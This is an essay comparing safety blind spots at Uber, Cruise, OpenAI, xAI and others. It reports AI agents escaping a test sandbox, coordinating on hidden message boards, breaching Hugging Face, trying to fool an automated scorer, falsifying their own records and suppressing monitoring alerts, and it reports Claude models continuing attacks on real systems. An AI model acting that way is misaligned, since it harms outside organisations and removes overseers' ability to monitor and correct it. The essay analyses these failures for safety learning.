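On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The best account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's records and video.

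The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Both weaknesses were needed to produce the failure, because the software could still have predicted her path if it had consistently identified her as a pedestrian.

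With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software calculated that the car was about to hit her. Uber had made the software wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms could have caused violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to act, and it named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing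 among the contributing factors.

The company had removed two other safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during tests because its radar and the self-driving system's radar might have interfered with each other. Until the autumn of 2017, the company had also put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

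Uber had driven the route about 50,000 times, but some of those trips probably had two people in the car, which makes them weaker evidence of how safe the car would be with only one person in it.

Uber knew about both dangers that combined in Tempe. It trained operators to deal with people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they met such people routinely. It also knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them in less than a year, although it rarely checked the videos. Research in other fields had long shown that people who supervise an automatic system stop paying attention. The NTSB found that Uber's group had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads.

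Five days before Uber's fatal self-driving crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in its testing operation, emailed executives and lawyers about safety problems. Corbett (2018) reports in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that several operators did not seem to have proper training. He also asked the company to put a second operator back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Five days was not long enough to retrain 254 operators in Tempe, but Uber could have stopped testing while it considered the email, instead of stopping only the day after the crash.

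The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019). By December 2018 Uber had restored the second operator, created a separate safety department, and changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo's own braking could stay on. This last change suggests that Uber could have kept the Volvo's braking on before the crash. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. That is only modest evidence that the software had improved in general, because Uber already knew what situation the software had to handle.

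### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors, had its worst accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

The public evidence about Cruise mostly concerns what the company did after the crash. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why officials had not immediately learned about the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the firm found some Cruise employees had known about it. According to Cruise's own summary of the findings, the company played or tried to play a 45-second video of the dragging in meetings with officials on 3 October. Internet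 problems interrupted the video in three of the meetings. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise's employees "remained silent" instead of explaining what the officials could not see.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting a different error, early news coverage that wrongly suggested their car had caused the accident. The programmer Dan Luu, who published a detailed summary of the law firm's report, notes that they told journalists and officials about the Nissan but left out other important information. Being right about the Nissan may have made it easier for them to see themselves as the injured party.

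Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had not intentionally misled regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Cruise had commissioned the investigation, so the finding about intent deserves some caution. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had given the government a false report about the crash.

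### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also sometimes encouraged their anger or urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it the following Monday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

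The developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised that statement as "relatively thin". Three days after the statement, OpenAI published a much fuller review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison welcomed and compared to a good engineering report on a service failure. In it, OpenAI is unusually frank about how it decided to launch. But nobody outside the company investigated the episode as the NTSB had investigated Uber's crash, so nearly everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI.

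The flattery probably arose from the way OpenAI trained the update. In training, the model writes answers, several scoring systems called reward signals rate them, and the training process adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them.

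OpenAI had also made other changes, such as using fresher data and improving how the model used its memory of a user. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose an honest answer normally scores 0.5 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.2 points. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.3 points, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. A team that tested the changes only one at a time would miss this reversal, because the honest answer would score higher in every test.

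OpenAI also tested the combined model, in four main ways:

- Offline evaluations used prepared sets of questions to measure such things as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations looked mostly for direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model. A flattering model can harm a user who has no bad intentions at all.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Some thought that its behaviour felt slightly off. Others worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
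- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although employees had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. Outside researchers had already described how user feedback could cause it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites work from 2023 on how users may reward an agreeable answer over a correct one.

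I think the most important weakness was that OpenAI used user approval twice, first to help train the model and then in the A/B tests to decide whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to please people would do well in a test of whether people were pleased, so the tests shared the training's main flaw and were less independent than they looked. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing.

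OpenAI then trusted good numbers over the unease of a few testers, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' comments look more persuasive now than they could have looked in April. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble, so it is unclear whether the company ignored a strong warning or comments that testers made about every update.

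OpenAI's handling of the announcement is better evidence of overconfidence. Before the problems began, the company wrongly expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not proactively announce it, and its release notes gave too little detail.

Monitoring after the release worked better than the tests before it. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Supporters of iterative deployment could reasonably count this as a success, though millions of people had used the model in the meantime.

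The harm the update did is hard to estimate. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) examined the episode that July, after a press article about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers. But ChatGPT had reinforced some users' delusions before April, so the update cannot explain all such cases.

In its review, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to the judgement of people who had talked to the model, to sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. The change to the blocking rule matters most, because a tester's vague unease might point to a problem that nobody has thought to measure, whereas a sycophancy test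 would catch only sycophancy. The review cannot show whether OpenAI kept these promises.

### Grok's changed instructions

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people publicly on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Adolf Hitler. The problem came from a few sentences added to Grok's instructions. xAI gives the model these instructions before every conversation, so the added sentences changed how Grok behaved towards everyone.

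There are two accounts of which change was responsible. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had updated Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial, xAI instead blamed a later code update, at about 11 pm on 7 July, which it said had accidentally restored old instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that these instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and that the code was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds xAI's explanation that the code made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users.

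Under both accounts, xAI was responsible for not checking what the change would do. It also had a recent warning from May 2025, when another change to Grok's instructions led the chatbot to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, as Ezell and colleagues describe. xAI said then that it would stop employees from changing the instructions without review. Such a review might not have caught an accident in the code, but the company now knew how much damage a small change could do. Asking Grok a few hundred test questions before the July update might well have revealed the problem.

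xAI did not publish an account of its testing like OpenAI's, and no employee is publicly known to have objected beforehand. It is therefore impossible to say whether the company thought a test was unnecessary or simply did not get round to one.

### Overconfidence or haste?

Several of these cases mix the three kinds of blind spot: dangers that nobody imagined, dangers that the organisation dismissed, and dangers that people noticed but did not address.

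| Case | Kind of blind spot | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft expected abuse but apparently did not imagine this form of it | Overconfidence in tests with friendly users |
| Uber in Tempe | Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks but thought one operator was protection enough, and did not act on Miller's warning in time | Overconfidence in the operator, and haste to run more cars |
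| Cruise | Employees knew about the dragging but did not make sure that officials did | Defensiveness towards officials |
| GPT-4o | Employees knew about sycophancy and some testers felt uneasy, but OpenAI launched | Overconfidence in its measurements |
| Grok | xAI had seen a change of instructions go wrong in May but did not prevent another | Haste or carelessness |

GPT-4o is the clearest case of overconfidence. OpenAI ran its usual tests and trusted the results too much. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to test for sycophancy.

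Uber is harder to classify. It expected its software to make mistakes, but it was too sure that a lone employee would stay alert for hours and catch them. However, it removed the second employee partly to run more cars, and a company in a hurry might have done the same while privately doubting that one person was enough.

The evidence about Tay is weaker. Lee wrote that the team had become comfortable with how Tay behaved, which suggests real confidence, but he was writing after the failure and had a reason to stress how careful Microsoft had been. Grok is the most likely case of simple haste, mainly because there is no sign that xAI ran a test whose results it could have trusted too much.

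Cruise fits neither explanation well. Its employees' silence about the dragging has more to do with honesty toward regulators than with confidence in a design. Cruise may also have been too sure that its cars could pull over safely after a collision, but the law firm's findings about its meetings with officials don't show whether it was.

These judgements partly depend on how much each company disclosed. OpenAI's overconfidence is easy to see because the company described its tests, its testers' doubts and its reasons for launching. If xAI had published the same information about Grok, it might have looked just as overconfident.

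## What did AI developers overlook in the 2026 agent incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission more than six weeks earlier. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives dates for what employees saw and did in those weeks, which makes it unusually good evidence of what they knew before the attack. But the company wrote this account itself, after the attack and with outside lawyers involved in the response.

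The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the most that each model could do, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that stop its commercial models from carrying out dangerous hacking tasks. That left the sandbox, which OpenAI had designed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, as other companies' main protection. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, was responsible for most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part.

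### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

The first signs appeared during training. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that it could not complete without files from the internet. The agent tried to get online anyway and failed. Within a week, agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate were leaving one another requests on a shared internal service, which became an improvised message board. OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed this at the time, but its staff had several later chances to act:

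| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions no decision |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the shared service | Took the service offline that day, then rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they had found |
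| 7 July | They had finished these repairs | Restarted the hacking tests |

The team that noticed the problem in late May had already seen agents communicating without permission and getting onto the internet, the two behaviours that made the July attack possible. OpenAI does not identify this team or say whom it told. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. But in OpenAI's account, the company did not explicitly decide to let a test continue until a month later. It may not have made any decision in May.

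OpenAI's failure to act in May probably also affected how the research model behaved. The model was in training while agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and some agents earned rewards for results they got by forbidden means. When OpenAI reviewed the training records after the attack, it found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had increased during training. If the company had acted in May, training would have had less time to reinforce this behaviour.

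By 27 June, the responders had connected the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and identified the message board. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. An alarm about hacking may have seemed normal to them because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. The staff also didn't know that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service the day before. OpenAI discovered this nine days later, and only because the agents had used the service so heavily that it stopped working.

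OpenAI handled some of the July repairs well. It took the service offline on the day it found the problem, preserved the evidence, and told the software's supplier about the weakness the next day. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, which responders had identified more than a week earlier, or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, which she developed to explain how warnings weakened as they moved up through NASA, fits this case well.

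Fixing particular weaknesses did not justify OpenAI's restarting the tests, because the agents were searching for any route that worked. They reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. AECL had made a similar mistake with the Therac-25. After one overdose, it redesigned a suspect switch but left other faults that could cause another overdose.

Stopping the test on 27 June alone would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI went further on 5 July, shutting down and rebuilding the whole service, and the agents still got out three days later. To prevent the attack, the company would have had to keep its hacking tests off until someone understood how the agents were communicating. Recognizing that need would have required someone to combine what the first team saw in May with what the responders saw in June.

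Executives had also received a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than a recollection. However, a concern about monitoring is much less specific than a prediction that agents would attack another company.

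OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) writes that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Sabin's blunter account seems fairer. Nobody could have known in May that Hugging Face would be the victim, but staff did not need hindsight to see that something was wrong when agents were using the internet without permission.

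### Was the attack a rare accident?

OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But persistent models and messages between agents were common in its own tests, and impossible tasks probably were too. The company had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been using message boards since May. ExploitGym had stated that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898.

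These unsolved tasks seem to have given the agents much of their reason to cheat. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and it isn't always easy to tell which. Even so, OpenAI could have set aside the tasks that no model had ever solved, or limited how long agents worked on them. OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

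OpenAI's claim is more reasonable if it means that few of the agents did this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the best figures. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's offices. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

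Hugging Face and OpenAI both say the agents were trying to find the test's answers. METR instead found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but their reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool this check, although as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer.

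METR's conclusion draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions, which is good evidence. However, the records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation also did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's handling of the incident. Jackson and Ford (2026) find this limit alarming in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. The account of the missed warnings therefore still depends mostly on OpenAI.

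### Why did OpenAI not notice the attack?

The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents downloaded four private collections of the company's code. They also accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other public models and datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to another problem in its research environment. Staff investigating that problem the next day found passwords and other credentials belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and made a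 public announcement on 21 July. It told others quickly once it understood what had happened, but by then the attack had been over for a week.

A fairly small spot check could have revealed the message board sooner. Suppose that OpenAI launched 40,000 agents, so that the 1,200 on the board made up 3% of them. If a reviewer had picked 50 agents at random and read their records, the chance of including at least one that used the board would have been

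$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78.$$

With 100 agents, the chance rises to about 95%. The real chance of discovery would have been lower, because the records were extremely long and a tired reviewer could have missed the important part. But the reviewer would not have needed to predict the attack or know what to look for, because some agents wrote openly and excitedly about finding one another.

OpenAI also had a tool that might have caught the attack. Its coding product, Codex, has an optional mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. After the attack, OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company had left the reviewer out of its internal tests, along with other safeguards. OpenAI had good reason to remove safeguards that would stop a model from showing what it could do,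 but a reviewer that only alerted staff would not have reduced a model's score. OpenAI seems to have treated the safeguards as a single package, so removing the restrictions also removed the warnings.

The company has since expanded its monitoring of internal tests and replayed the July records through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but as with Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the developers already knew what had gone wrong. The result would also mean more if it included the number of false alarms, because a monitoring system can catch everything by raising so many that staff stop paying attention.

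### What an outside investigator had wrongly assumed

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR staff members who investigated the attack, later wrote that she had begun with a fundamentally wrong idea of what had happened. She listed five mistakes:

- She thought that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several others. In fact, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were working together.
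- She had heard that agents were leaving notes for one another, and assumed that they occasionally came across one another's files. She did not expect several active message boards.
- She thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, when most of them wanted to learn about the scorer.
- She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the group.
- She was surprised by how hard the agents worked to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

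Cotra already knew about the attack when she made these mistakes. She investigates AI misbehaviour professionally and still could not picture the attack's scale, so OpenAI's staff could hardly have predicted it in May. The attack also surprised Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who said it "felt very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

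California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. His office argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these claims.

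OpenAI could have prevented the attack without foreseeing that 700 agents would target one company together. Its staff had seen that their sandbox leaked, which was reason enough to stop testing even if they could not predict what would happen. Bonta's phrase goes too far if it means that someone should have foreseen the attack. Cotra's surprise is a good defence of OpenAI's failure to imagine it, but does little to excuse the decision to keep testing, because she had not been there to see the leak.

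### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, so Anthropic took about three months to notice them.

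The cause was much simpler at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The test machines were connected to the internet, so Claude could get online without defeating a sandbox. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor it had hired to help test its models, The Record reports.

This was a common-cause failure, like the one in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o. The tests of Claude should have had two protections. The closed network would keep the models away from real targets, and if that failed, their training might lead them to stop when they recognised that a target was real. In the fictional scenario, the models had to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Presenting the exercise as fiction was safe only if the models couldn't reach real systems. Once the network was open, the scenario gave them a reason to treat real organisations as part of the exercise,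 so the open network weakened the second protection too.

The models did not all respond to the scenario in the same way. CyberScoop describes what each did after it encountered signs that its target was real:

| Model | Response |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the systems were live and continued the attack |
| Mythos 5 | Noticed signs of the open internet, but concluded that it was still in a simulation because the system date was 2026 |
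| Unreleased test model | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 is the clearest example of the two protections failing together. Opus 4.7 failed differently, because it continued even after it had identified the target as real. The unreleased model was the newest of the three, so its behaviour might reflect better training, but three models and a handful of tests are far too few to establish this.

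Anthropic could not have relied on a spot check to find these incidents. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had affected real organisations (figures quoted in Willison, 2026). Four of the six affected the same organisation. Someone who read 100 records at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of finding one of the six.

Before the first test, anyone at Anthropic or Irregular could easily have checked the connection by trying to load a public web page from one of the machines. The incident is a safety blind spot because such an easy check was available, even though no employee is known to have seen a warning. A misunderstanding about whether the machines were online suggests that neither company had made this check, perhaps because each thought it was the other's job.

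One misunderstanding exposed three unrelated organisations to Anthropic's models. A similar mistake could affect several AI developers at once if they bought tests from the same contractor and relied on the same set-up. Each might also take the others' lack of trouble as evidence that the tests were safe.

Anthropic acted quickly once it began looking. It halted all its hacking tests, and on Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and CyberScoop. Two of the organisations said they had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it made its announcement on Thursday.

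Anthropic made this search only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem, and it might otherwise have taken much longer to look. Google took longer to come forward. As Millar noted, it announced on 18 September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May.

### How many incidents were there?

California alleges in its lawsuit that the attack on Hugging Face was part of a much larger pattern. OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These incidents were not necessarily attacks on other companies. California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about them (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

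The count of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing when OpenAI discovered each one. After July, OpenAI searched the records of millions of training and test runs for misbehaviour. If it discovered most of the incidents this way, the count is high partly because the company searched harder. If staff knew about many of them before July, the attack on Hugging Face looks much less like an outlier, and the decision to continue testing looks much worse.

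California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This was before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew about the access in June, it had a much stronger warning than the message board, because its agents had already obtained data from someone else's systems. If it found out later, its monitoring had failed, and it could not have told the Australian government any sooner.

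OpenAI says the lawsuit unfairly singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Google, with different staff and models, also let their agents reach real targets, which partly supports OpenAI's claim and suggests that the industry as a whole was too confident in its test environments. But in one respect, OpenAI was in a worse position before its attack than Anthropic was. Anthropic had not looked at the records that would have revealed its problem, whereas some OpenAI employees had seen agents on the internet and others had decided that a test could continue.

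OpenAI detected its next escape much faster. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet, and OpenAI's new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. OpenAI says a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. California adds that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for two more hours before reviewers intervened. Both accounts can be true, because a person can look at an alert promptly and still take a long time to decide what to do. Even with much faster detection, a fast-moving agent could still do a lot of harm in two hours.

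Monitoring may also be less dependable than this episode suggests. According to the lawsuit, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that can both escape a sandbox and disable monitoring could defeat two safeguards that OpenAI needs to work independently.

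## Is overconfidence the cause, or are pressure, ignorance and hindsight?

Anyone who judges NASA, AECL or OpenAI today knows how things turned out, and so is open to hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, listed four possible outcomes, and asked how likely each had been, given the facts in the account. He didn't tell one group the outcome, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of the four had happened.

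| Ending | Estimate by students who did not know the ending | Estimate by students who thought this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

At most one of these endings can be true, yet every group thought the facts had pointed towards its own. Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. Their estimates were still too high, so people can't remove the bias just by trying to ignore what they know.

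In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the same effect on a question about safety. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought the risk justified the expense. They told another group that the city had gone without the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of that group judged the city negligent. A court hearing California's case against OpenAI would have to guard against this effect.

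Hindsight can make a warning look clearer than it was, but it can't create a record of one. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company's staff traced an alert to a message board those agents used. Outsiders don't know how many other alerts the same staff handled that month, or how many of those looked just as bad and turned out to be harmless.

### Accidents without a comparison

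Investigators also study an unusual sample of organisations, because almost nobody holds an inquiry into a success. In December 1968, NASA's Apollo 8 mission sent three astronauts around the Moon on only the third flight of the Saturn V rocket. On the second flight, eight months earlier, the rocket had shaken violently and two of its engines had shut down early. NASA worked out the causes and changed the rocket, but did not test the new version on an uncrewed flight first. It was also racing the Soviet Union. The mission went well, and people remember the decision as bold. If the crew had died, an inquiry could have used the same facts to describe an overconfident agency under pressure to meet a deadline.

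Suppose 80 of the 100 companies in a hazardous industry are very confident and 20 are modest, and one in ten of each kind has a serious accident. Investigators of the ten accidents will find that eight happened at very confident companies. They may well blame confidence, although it made no difference to the risk. To discover this, they would also have to study the 90 companies that had no accident.

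A fair test would compare confident organisations with modest ones, using judgements people recorded before they knew the result. AI developers could easily produce some of this evidence. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, but an outsider can't judge the staff's confidence from that rate without knowing what rate they had forecast. If they had expected 5%, they were too pessimistic about the model, and if they had expected one run in 10,000, they were far too sure of it.

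Near misses would help too, since they are much more common than accidents. Asianet Newsable also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to evade monitoring. The useful comparison would be between how serious staff thought each incident was at the time and how serious it turned out to be.

Studies comparing many ordinary firms in roughly this way have conflicting results. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, in *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, found higher injury rates at firms with overconfident chief executives. The link was stronger where headquarters made more of the decisions and weaker where labour unions had more influence, which suggests that other people can restrain a confident boss. But *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and improved corporate workplace safety* reports significantly fewer industrial accidents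 under such executives. The proposed reason is that they keep investing when money is tight and others would cut back, and the effect was largest in firms short of cash.

Both effects could be real, since confidence might lead one boss to take more risks and another to buy new equipment. But neither study bears closely on AI developers. Researchers usually call a chief executive overconfident if he holds on to share options that a cautious person would have cashed in, which measures his faith in the share price. Workplace injuries are also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had mistaken a good injury record for evidence that the plant itself was safe.

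A leader's experience may matter more than his confidence. Researchers writing in Claims Journal (2026) report about 24% fewer injuries at firms whose chief executives had grown up amid severe floods, hurricanes or earthquakes than at similar firms. They checked whether these executives were simply more averse to risk and concluded that they were not. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?* reports that overconfident chief executives tend to repeat their mistakes, which would do more damage at an AI company than a single bad decision.

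### The case that AI companies are overconfident

The best-known charge of overconfidence comes from David Robinson, who explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that the company's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as Mint reports. He says staff work in "perpetual sprints" from one launch to the next and repair what breaks, which he thinks guarantees regular failures.

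Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He argues that they learned their confidence from work in which it served them well. A story told by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fits this argument. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls how he and his colleagues at the payments company Stripe stayed up all night to finish a connection to the credit-card networks that should have taken nine months. Someone who has done that has good reason to think that official schedules are too cautious. But they knew by the next day whether the connection worked, whereas a sandbox gives no such signal when it leaks.

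Robinson wants frontier developers to work more like airports and nuclear plants. In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), he gives the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Airlines expect mistakes like this and have other checks to stop them from causing a crash. Robinson asks AI companies to hire people who already know how to build such checks, and not to create much more capable systems until new science can show that those systems will behave safely when nobody is watching.

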